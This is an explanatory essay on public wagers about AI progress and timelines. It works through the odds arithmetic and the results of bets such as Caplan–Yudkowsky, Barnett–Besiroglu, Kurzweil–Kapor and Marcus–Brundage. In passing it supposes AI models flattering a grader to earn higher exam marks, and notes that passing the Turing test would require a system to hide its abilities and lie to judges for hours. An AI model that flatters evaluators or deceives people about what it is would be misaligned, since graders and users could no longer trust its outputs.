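If the stakes earn the market return and nobody takes a cut, Ana needs just over a 50% chance of winning, whether the bet lasts two years or a hundred. Her charity gets 2 × *b* × 1.07*ᵗ* if she wins, compared with *b* × 1.07*ᵗ* if she never bets, so the growth cancels out.

Buffett did something like this. According to Gwern, he didn't let Long Bets hold the money. The original $640,000 went into a US Treasury bond, which was worth $1 million by 2012, and then into shares of Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway.

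People with less money can open a joint investment account that pays out to the winner. In *Long Term Bets* (2019), Kaufman says he has used one and suggests that a trusted friend could also hold and invest the stakes. He calculates that Long Bets would end up with 41% of the total on a 30-year bet, assuming 4% growth and 2% inflation.

The example with the longest term is about human lifespan rather than AI. Baer and colleagues describe a bet between two scientists who study ageing, Jay Olshansky and Steven Austad, on whether anyone born in 2000 will live to 150. It runs until 2150. Each put $300 into a trust fund, and they calculated that the prize would pass $500 million if nobody touched it. That requires growth of roughly 10% a year for 150 years, which would be hard to sustain.

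Bettors can also link the payment to the market without setting any money aside. LessWrong's *Bets registry* lists a $3,000 bet between Robin Hanson and Joshua Fox whose stake rises and falls with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They bet on whether the first generally intelligent machines to hold most of the world's computing power will be copies of human brains or designs made from scratch. MacAskill and Moll chose a simpler arrangement, in which the loser pays at the end and the amount rises with consumer prices. Each side can keep its money in shares until then but has to trust the other to pay.

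### What is a win worth after the machines succeed?

Ana, who bets on early success, wins only if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Money might matter very little by then, because goods could be so plentiful that another $100 would make no difference to her, or because AI could have killed everyone. But the world could also be an ordinary one where companies have hardly begun to use the machines, since the survey definitions don't require adoption.

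Suppose a dollar in that world is worth *v* times as much to her as a dollar in a world where the machines have failed. If she risks *a* to win *b*, her break-even chance becomes

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *v* × *b*).

If a dollar is worth a quarter as much to her after the machines succeed (*v* = 0.25), she needs their chance of success to be 80%, instead of 50%, to break even on a bet at even odds. She could sincerely believe that the chance is 60% and still be right to refuse. If *v* is zero, she should refuse at any odds, because her winnings would be worth nothing to her.

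The effect can also go the other way. If Ana expected to lose her job to AI and badly needed the money, a dollar might be worth twice as much to her if she won the bet as if she lost. She would then accept even odds if she put her chance of winning at 33%, because the bet would be a kind of insurance. Nobody can work out her probability from the bet without knowing what she expects life to be like after machines surpass humans.

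### Paying first

Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem in a bet they made in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky can therefore spend his winnings before the world ends, if he is right. Under Caplan's published terms, the world has not ended if any humans with biological bodies are "running around" on the Earth's surface, which should be easy to check.

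At a return of 2% a year above inflation, $100 grows to $129 over the 13 years. If Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at *d*, he expects to repay (1 − *d*) × $200. He gains if this is less than $129, so *d* has to be above about 35%. This threshold depends heavily on the interest rate.

| Real return a year | What $100 becomes by 2030 | Chance of doom above which Yudkowsky gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
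| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $201 | 0% |

For Caplan, the bet is mainly about the last row. If real interest rates stay below 5.5%, he earns more from Yudkowsky than he would from lending the money safely. He thinks rates above that are unlikely, but far more likely than doom.

The bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky thought doom by 2030 was more than 35% likely. In a comment under Caplan's post, he explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan had kept winning. He proposed the bet, partly as a joke, to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He wrote that it didn't necessarily reflect a strong view, though he conceded that people might draw something from his instinct that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

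Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked under the same post how the bet differed from an ordinary loan. Financially, it hardly does. A bank can't collect after the end of the world either, so anyone who expects that and can borrow at 3% would do better to borrow from a bank than to promise a friend 5.5%. Sumner's own answer was that the bet puts two well-known people on record.

### Ten thousand euros on 2027

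People have since bet larger sums using the same design. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo or an organisation of his choice €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028. Colbourn had said that AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom. Grilo puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

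Grilo calculated his opportunity cost by assuming that shares return 5% a year above inflation. At that rate, his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 over the 3.67 years of the bet. He therefore needed a 60% chance of getting the full €20,000 to break even, and he expected about 90%. The chance of extinction hardly affects his calculation, and he worries instead about whether Colbourn will pay.

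By the same arithmetic, Colbourn should expect to gain if he thinks the chance of extinction before the deadline is above 40%. In the discussion he gave himself a roughly 50% chance of never having to repay, so the bet fits his stated beliefs. But he also said that his main motive was to show how seriously he takes the danger, and that PauseAI needed the money far more in 2024 than it would in 2028.

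Several readers thought Colbourn had made a bad deal. One suggested borrowing €10,000 and paying back about €15,000. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year. Another reader objected that people who lose money on bets to gain publicity make it harder to learn anything from bets. The objection seems right, although Colbourn was open about his reasons.

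### Could the same design work for 2050?

Paying $100 now to get $200 back at the end of 2050 is worse than investing the money at a real return of 5%, even if repayment is certain, because the $100 would grow to about $323 over those 24 years. The LessWrong register lists an extreme case, in which Yudkowsky and a member called MixedNuts set $100 in 2012 against $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112, which works out to a real return of 0.7% a year.

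A bettor who puts the chance at 50% would break even if the repayment were twice $323. Suppose Ben pays Ana $100 now, and Ana owes him $645 in today's money if machines can't do every task by the end of 2050. If Ana gives machines a 60% chance, she expects to repay 0.4 × $645 = $258, less than the $323 that the $100 would become. Ben gives them a 30% chance and expects to receive 0.7 × $645 ≈ $452. Both expect a profit, and Ana has the use of the $100 whatever happens to the economy.

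This assumes that Ana is still alive, solvent and willing to pay in 2051. The more the repayment grows, the more she has to gain by not paying.

### Default, death and disputed terms

Ben could ask Ana to set aside money or property as security, but that would take away most of the benefit of paying her first. In the discussion of Grilo's bet, critics said that Colbourn would have to lock up at least €20,000 to guarantee the repayment, so he might as well give €10,000 of it to PauseAI and skip the bet. Colbourn had offered to bet up to $250,000 against other people and found it hard to guarantee repayment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. A third party could hold the money, but both sides would have to trust it. A contract secured on cryptocurrency would need a large extra deposit in case prices fell.

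The people most willing to take such bets may also be the riskiest to lend to. Someone who expects the world to end by 2028 has little reason to save for a debt due that year. If the world survives and they still think it is in danger, they may prefer to spend the money on preventing disaster. Grilo replies that Colbourn won't be much more worried in 2028 than he was in 2024, and Colbourn says he values his reputation more than the stake.

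Even a small annual risk of default adds up over decades. If the loser of an even bet has a 3% chance each year of dying, going bankrupt or disappearing without paying, the winner has a 0.97²⁴ ≈ 48% chance of being paid after 24 years. A bettor who would certainly pay, but who faces this risk from the other side, needs a 1 / (1 + 0.48) ≈ 68% chance of winning to break even.

Death clauses reduce the risk in different ways. Yudkowsky's main heir takes over his debt to Caplan, but only if the inheritance exceeds $200. If Caplan or Karnofsky dies before their bet ends, nobody pays, but one of three substitute judges still names a winner. Cancelling the payment makes sense if the aim is to find out who was right, but it makes the stake matter less the older the bettors are.

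Someone must also decide who has won. Caplan judges his own bet with Karnofsky, who trusts him to count even "weird" output, such as things that AI systems build in space for their own purposes. Moll and MacAskill rely on official statistics. If the first figures show growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions don't change the result. If the government stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter decides, but they haven't chosen one yet.

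Unclear terms can favour one side of a bet. In January 2026 a commenter on Grilo's post about expert forecasts raised this problem with a Metaculus definition of AGI that Grilo had suggested for bets. The commenter argued that people who expect AGI soon would gain if a system that isn't general met the definition, and people who expect it late would gain if the question was too ambiguous ever to resolve.

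A bet on whether machines will surpass people at every task by 2050 would probably favour the side that expects it to happen later. To win, Ana would have to satisfy a judge that no task remained at which people were better or cheaper, while Ben would need to find only one such task.

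## How have public bets on AI progress turned out?

People have bet on specific measures of AI progress, such as exam grades, scores on standard tests and economic growth, rather than on whether AI will surpass humans at every task. The side that expected slower progress lost the few bets that have ended. But most of the bets run until 2027 or later, and people who bet on slow progress usually can't win before the deadline.

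### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu responded with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, in which they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen. Challengers could bet at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or risk $3 to win $1 with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

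Two people accepted. Tomás B., a LessWrong member, staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, so he needed a 50% chance of at least two milestones to break even. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 deadline and needed a 75% chance.

| Milestone | Barnett's view in hindsight | About three years after the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Scores were already heading above 90% | Met |
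| A training run that used over 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | Would happen by 2026 if computing kept growing at its existing rate | Not settled |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine | Met |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in the APPS test | Incorrect programs could pass the test | Met |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Possibly easier than he had believed | Met in 2025 |
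| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | Still thought this one was hard | Not met |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | 100,000 miles is not very far | Not met |

Barnett's prediction about MATH was the first to look wrong. The best published score had been 6.9%, but in June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored over 50%. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that many required only a standard formula. He also noticed that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could do. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030.

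He conceded both bets in March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline. He didn't think he had lost yet, because although GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. But he expected to lose, and thought any win would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023, and both men paid.

So nobody had to rule on exactly when models passed the three benchmarks, or standard tests. The Olympiad result has a clearer date. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that models reached gold-medal standard in 2025, although none solved the sixth problem. Counting the benchmarks, models have passed more than the two milestones the challengers needed.

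People can easily interpret the terms of the training milestone differently. One reader thought that OpenAI's new funding made it almost certain that the milestone would be met by the end of 2023. Barnett replied that a company would have to spend the $1 billion on a single model, so a $2 billion supercomputer that trained ten models might not count.

Barnett and Besiroglu had also chosen a risky counting rule, because they lost if any two of the seven milestones happened. Suppose each had only a 25% chance of happening by the deadline. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least two would be

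1 − 0.75⁷ − 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 56%.

If the seven milestones were independent, they would probably lose, even though each milestone was unlikely. If the milestones would either all be reached or all be missed, they would have only a 25% chance of losing. The real chance was probably in between, because the same general improvements in AI help with mathematics, programming and exams but help less with getting a robot to handle a dinner plate.

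Barnett hadn't looked closely at the benchmarks himself, but he was surprised that so few people accepted, since anyone familiar with them could have seen that the terms were bad for him.

### Did the milestones test the original claim?

Some readers objected that the offer didn't contradict the post. Its author had given dangerous AI a chance of just over 30%, while the bets required 50% or 75%. Barnett answered that the milestones were far easier than dangerous AI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. The post's author disagreed about the robot and the car. He could imagine an AI that was superb at writing software but had a poor grasp of the physical world, and such an AI might be dangerous before it could wash dishes.

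Barnett made a similar distinction after conceding the bet, which he lost decisively. His median year for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant doing very well in college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming human life. He thought the single most likely date for that transformation was in the mid-2030s, but that regulation or war could delay it for decades.

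One reader thought Barnett should have changed his view more. The bet was a failed attempt to refute the claim that dangerous AI could arrive between 2025 and 2029. But the result supports that claim only to the extent that dangerous AI was more likely if AI quickly reached high benchmark scores. Barnett had always expected a long gap between good benchmark scores and large economic effects, so for him the result was weak evidence about that gap.

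### An exam and five pictures

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan reported that ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100, a D, on his labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and doubted that AI was an exception. Barnett explained in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that the D was impressive because computers had barely been able to understand English ten years earlier.

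Barnett and Caplan bet $500 each, and Barnett paid his share in advance. Barnett wins if an AI of his choice gets at least an A− on five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029, with one attempt at each. Caplan marks the answers, but Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who may replace an unfair exam with an older one. Each side needs roughly a 50% chance of winning to break even.

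Caplan would not have been surprised if AI had earned a C on his midterm in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. Within three months, GPT-4 took the same exam and Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, well above the 60 needed for an A. He wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that "Base rates have clearly failed me."

Caplan had suspected that GPT-4 might have been trained on the answers he had published online, so he gave it a midterm from a new course with no earlier exams. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

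Caplan still didn't concede, because he thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That is about right if the AI gets an A 90% of the time and the exams are independent, since it would then have an 89% chance of getting at least five As in six. The one-attempt rule also matters, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. On a question about student loans, GPT-4 answered "false" in the run that Caplan marked and got 4 out of 10. In Barnett's run it answered "true", and Barnett gave it full marks.

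Neither man appears to have announced a settlement. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, a later post on his newsletter Bet On It, Caplan wrote that Barnett "seems likely to beat me". In February 2025, traders on the prediction site Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning the exam bet, in a market listed on the page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

One good criticism of Caplan's base rate, from a reader of his original post, was that someone who bets against every new technology will be right 95% of the time but miss every one that transforms the world. Others questioned the exam. Caplan took marks off GPT-4's answer for omitting the claim that an experiment with a universal basic income would persuade supporters that the policy was misguided. Two readers thought he was penalising the answer for conflicting with his politics. One wondered whether future models would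 get better marks by flattering the grader.

The blogger Scott Alexander won a bet on AI much closer to the deadline. He bet in June 2022 that within three years an AI would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly from a description. It had to get every element right in at least three of five pictures. According to *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025), he claimed victory after three months with images from Google's Imagen, but an independent evaluator found that they weren't good enough. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also failed in January 2024. ChatGPT 4o passed in June 2025, the month of the deadline.

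Alexander correctly predicted that AI would pass the test within three years, but he was badly wrong to claim after three months that it already had. If he had been the only judge, the record would show AI passing almost three years before it clearly did.

### Passing for human by 2029

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In the test, which Alan Turing described in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which, so the bet depends on the machine's ability to deceive as well as its intelligence. Turing left out many details, such as how long the conversations should last.

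Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, fills them in:

1. A committee of three, with a member for each side and one in the middle, chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know.
2. Each judge chats with the computer and the three foils for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of conversation in all.
3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human.
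4. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils.

The computer would therefore fail if all three judges took it for a person but found it the least human of the four.

The ranking is surprisingly hard to pass even for a perfect imitation. If the judges all agree on the order, the computer has to come first or second out of four. A machine that was no different from the foils would have a 50% chance of doing so. (Its chance is higher when the judges disagree, because ties count in its favour.)

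Each session includes at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee's decision on this could determine who wins the bet. A machine with a 50% chance of passing each independent trial would have an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three, but only a 12.5% chance of passing all three.

A very capable system could also fail because its developers trained it not to pose as a person. Under the rules, the computer should answer in as human a way as possible and may invent a life story. A system would lose if it told a judge who asked that it was an AI, or if it translated a poem into twelve languages in a few seconds. To pass, it would have to hide much of its ability and lie consistently for two hours at a time.

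Kurzweil or his representative can choose the computer, so he needs only one suitable system. A developer could build one for the bet or adjust an existing model to imitate a person well. But if AI companies refuse to let their best models pose as people, Kurzweil might have to use a weaker one. Kapor could then win even if machines outperformed people at most intellectual work.

Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win his bet. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on Metaculus, and in October 2025 forecasters there gave him an 85% chance of winning. Traders on Manifold gave him a 63% chance in February 2025.

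### Offers that Musk didn't take up

Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, has spent years trying to get people who are more confident about AI progress to bet. In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that AGI would probably exist by 2029, and Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the sum. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) report in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that other supporters raised the total to $500,000 within days.

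For Musk to win, AI would have had to pass at least three of five tests. Marcus had drawn them up with the computer scientist Ernest Davis:

- follow the plot and characters of a film;
- answer questions about a novel that go beyond its literal text;
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

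Musk had not replied by the time the article appeared. In 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. After an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million, Marcus challenged Musk again in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. There is no sign that Musk accepted.

At the end of 2025 the LessWrong member jessicata, who reviews AI predictions every year, judged Musk's claim mostly false, but added that AI's uneven abilities made the claim hard to evaluate. Marcus would probably have won, but Musk didn't bet, so no list of completed bets includes this case.

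We also can't tell from his silence what he believed. Half a million dollars is trivial to him, as Wadhwa and Marcus admitted, and he would have gained little by arguing over what counts as a competent cook.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024 they agreed on ten tasks for AI, four of them taken almost unchanged from the challenge to Musk. Brundage wins $2,000 if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027 and loses $20,000 if it can't.

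Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are within the reach of ordinary adults, two require an expert and four would test the most talented people alive. The AI must be able to:

1. watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers or inventions;
2. read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and motives;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without made-up facts;
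4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert;
7. write fiction and non-fiction books worthy of a Pulitzer prize, with little or no human help;
8. write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, on the same condition;
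9. make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize, on the same condition;
10. convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Even if AI does all of the first six, Brundage needs two of the last four. If those four had equal and independent chances of success, each chance would have to be about 70% for him to reach the 91% he needs to break even. That is a high probability for a Nobel-worthy discovery within three years, which supports the view of a reader who told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

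Other terms help Brundage. Different AI systems can do different tasks, and none of the tasks involves physical work, partly because he had paid less attention to robotics. The judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if they think AI could do it with, for example, $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the proof task was narrowed to papers that rely mainly on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, though the AI still has to convert all 20 papers.

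The $20,000 is a smaller penalty than it looks, because both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins. The result decides only who chooses the charities. If Brundage thinks a dollar to Marcus's charity does half as much good as a dollar to his own, losing would cost him the equivalent of $10,000 and winning would gain him $1,000, which halves the stakes but leaves the odds unchanged.

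In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of the year. jessicata judged him correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. A reader replied that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably pass the programming task too.

Newer evidence on programming is mixed. Planned Obsolescence describes AI agents that built a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer) better than most people had expected, though "not perfectly". The bet requires bug-free code. A compiler also has an exact specification and many ready-made tests, whereas a non-expert may not know what they want until they see the first version.

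Long creative work seems further off. *Hurtling through 2026* asked two AI models, Sol and Fable, about a similar milestone, which is for AI to turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure or visual novel as good as a named favourite. Both said AI clearly hadn't reached it. Two models' opinions are weak evidence, and a panel of human judges might be stricter or more lenient.

Neither Marcus nor Brundage appears to have published a new assessment in 2026. A score from the end of 2025 is out of date after ten months of rapid progress, and the judges will also have to consider more than a year of progress still to come. They may take months to decide, so the result might not be known until well into 2028.

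### Bets on the economy

William MacAskill's bet with Benjamin Moll on American growth is less than two months old. Moll proposed it on X on 14 August 2026, and Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) soon brought it to a wider audience of economists. It is three separate bets at 4:1 odds.

| Expects fast growth | Stake | Expects no such growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
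| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. It wins if real output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. The bet can end early only if official figures show such a quarter. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, if MacAskill wins, his $40,000 would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

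Output per person grew by about 2% a year in the 20th century, so to win, the fast-growth side needs about seven years' normal growth in a single year. The published terms don't include either side's reasons for its estimate, but Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between two other people, shows how people can arrive at such estimates. One debater gives a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks. The other, Matt, gives a 10–20% chance once AI has spread through the economy.

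The first debater should take MacAskill's side only if AI has at least a 31% chance of automating that much work in time, since 0.31 × 65% ≈ 20%. Matt should probably never take it, because he gives explosive growth at most a 20% chance even if the automation happens. The comparison is rough because the debaters defined explosive growth in their own way.

Barnett has also bet on economic growth, with Ted Sanders. According to Bet On It, the bet covers two possible signs of an AI boom before 2043: world output more than 30% above its previous yearly peak, or a similar jump in energy use. Caplan offered to bet against Barnett on the same theme, even while expecting to lose the exam bet. Caplan's positions are consistent, because an AI can get an A in economics without noticeably affecting the economy.

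Some bettors include so many conditions that they weaken their own side. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy would still look normal three years later. DeBoer would win only if every condition on a long list held, including that no official occupational category would lose half its jobs. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, warned that a tiny category could shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 and make deBoer lose. Leaving that risk aside, Kling gave him about a 60% chance of winning. Ten independent conditions, each with a 95% chance of holding, would also have about a 60% chance of all holding.

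### Why early results favour fast progress

The table below shows where the main bets now stand, including the one between Caplan and Holden Karnofsky on world output. The third column gives the chance of winning that the side expecting fast or dramatic change needs to break even, ignoring interest.

| Bet | Deadline | Break-even chance | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomás B. against Barnett and Besiroglu | 1 January 2026 | 50% | Won by concession |
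| Helm-Burger against Barnett and Besiroglu | 1 January 2030 | 75% | Won by concession |
| Brundage against Marcus | End of 2027 | 91% | Open |
| Barnett against Caplan | 30 January 2029 | About 50% | Open, Barnett ahead |
| Kurzweil against Kapor | End of 2029 | 50% | Open, Kurzweil favoured |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | End of 2033 | 20% | Open |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | End of 2044 | 17% | Open |

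Including Alexander's bet on pictures, the side that expected fast progress has won all three settled bets. But Tomás B. and Helm-Burger won on the same list of milestones, so the three wins amount to two separate results.

The timing also favours the optimists. Someone who bets that AI will pass a test by 2030 can win as soon as it does, but the opponent has to wait until 2030. Suppose people made ten such bets in 2022, and AI passes three of the tests by 2026 and two more by 2030. In 2026 the optimists lead 3–0, although the final score will be 5–5. A fair count would include only bets whose deadlines have passed, which leaves Tomás B.'s and Alexander's.

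The size of the bettors' errors is better evidence than the number of bets won and lost. Caplan expected AI to take until 2029 to get As even half the time, and GPT-4 got one within three months. Barnett expected MATH to remain difficult for years, but the best score rose from 6.9% to over 50% within about two months of his offer. Both men had judged AI by a weak model's results without considering what a larger one could do.

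The criteria that AI met early are marked written tests, and developers can train a model on similar questions as often as they like. The dishwashing robot and the reliable Tesla involve the physical world, where training is slower and mistakes break things. Barnett thought in hindsight that the Tesla milestone was too easy, but it was still unmet when AI passed the mathematics and programming tests that he had once considered hard.

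Economic growth also depends on whether people use the technology. In 2025 Barnett wrote that he expected US growth to stay below 15% in every year before 2030, even though he thought a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress would look roughly right until about 2029. If he is correct, a sceptic could win bets on the economy this decade while losing bets on AI's exam results.

### Who bets, and on what

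The same few people made several of these bets. Barnett bet against fast progress in 2022 and for it in 2023. Caplan took the sceptical side of two bets in the table. Besiroglu conceded the milestone bet in 2023, and by 2025 he had bet Daniel Litt that within five years AI could write number theory papers good enough for a top journal, at a cost of $100,000 or less each. He got 3:1 odds in his favour, so he needs only a 25% chance of winning to break even, and the bet doesn't show that he expects to win. These bettors read each other's work and choose similar criteria, and their results don't show what AI researchers or economists in general think.

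People also choose which bets to make. Caplan had won 24 in a row before he bet on his exams. A reader of Bet On It asked whether he simply picked bets he was very likely to win because the other side was being unreasonable. If the bets are independent, someone with a 95% chance of winning each one has a 29% chance of winning 24 in a row. With an 80% chance of winning each one, the chance of such a streak is about 1 in 200. The streak is good evidence that Caplan can recognise a safe bet, although he thought the exam bet was fairly safe too.

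One of those wins shows that the result of a bet may be poor evidence about the original disagreement. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left 30 days after the deadline. The original argument was about whether the Union would fall apart. It didn't, but Caplan would still have lost if Britain had left on time.

The strongest selection effect may come from the bets that nobody makes. The AI Bookie, the magazine column that Welty and colleagues ran, printed a bet on whether voice interfaces would become the standard, and later took up whether machine learning would outgrow the need for data labelled by people. But nobody challenged Eric Horvitz's ten predictions. Readers may have agreed with him, or disagreed but preferred not to say so in public. Either way, the outcomes of his predictions won't count as wins or losses in anyone's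 betting record.

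## How accurate were earlier predictions of human-level machines?

Few public bets on AI are more than a few years old, but researchers have predicted dates for human-level machines since the 1950s. Every date that has passed was wrong, because machines still can't do everything people can. How the predictors chose their dates is worth examining, because forecasters who now say 2050 may be making the same mistakes.

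### What the pioneers predicted

Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, traced many of the early predictions to their original texts. The table adds some later ones.

| Predictor | Year | Prediction | Date | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | A machine passes his test 30% of the time | 2000 | Yes |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | Yes |
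| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a person can | 1980 | Yes |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | Machines can do nearly everything the intellect can, "within a generation" | Mid-1990s | Yes |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | A machine far beyond any human intellect | 1984–2004 | Yes |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI, once supercomputers match the brain's speed | 2010 | Yes |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Yes |
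| Ray Kurzweil | 2002 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | No |

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his latest date has not yet passed. Kurzweil has bet on his date, which he has called one of his "key (and consistent) predictions", according to *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a study of published forecasts.

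Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, was among the boldest. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he announced that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the passage, in which Simon expects the machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Nobody can check a deadline like that. In 1960 he was more definite, writing that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". (Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* dates this sentence to 1965, but the prediction fails with either starting year.)

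Simon could well have meant that machines would be able to do every job, although Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. Muehlhauser's reason is that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, but people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at every job. If a machine did ten times as much accounting as a person and only twice as much gardening, its owner might use it for accounting and pay people to garden. Simon probably did not mean that machines would do every job more cheaply than people, which the 2016 survey definition requires.

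Good, a mathematician, hedged more. In 1959 he guessed the machine would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years, assuming someone built it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. If he meant a 60% chance, for example, he was giving only about a 30% chance that it would be built in the first 20 years. In 1962 he guessed 1978, which was 16 years away. By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away.

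In 1961, at age 33, Minsky said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. The best-known prediction attributed to him, that a human-level machine would exist in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach. Minsky denied saying it, and another researcher said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, giving it as "Ronald". It would be unfair to count the 1970 prediction against Minsky, although his 1967 prediction also failed.

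Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He gave no date, so his view doesn't appear in lists of failed or successful predictions.

In Muehlhauser's reading of the history, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, contrary to the common joke that AI researchers have promised it in 20 years ever since the field began. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that gave advice in one narrow field. The collection of predictions he examined has only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec.

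### A poll that has come due

In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". Michie published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

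Grace (2015) interprets the middle group differently in *Michie and overoptimism*. The poll seems to have offered only about five answers, so people who expected to wait 35 years may have had to choose 50 years. On this interpretation, nearly three-quarters of respondents chose 50 years or more, and the median answer was 50 years.

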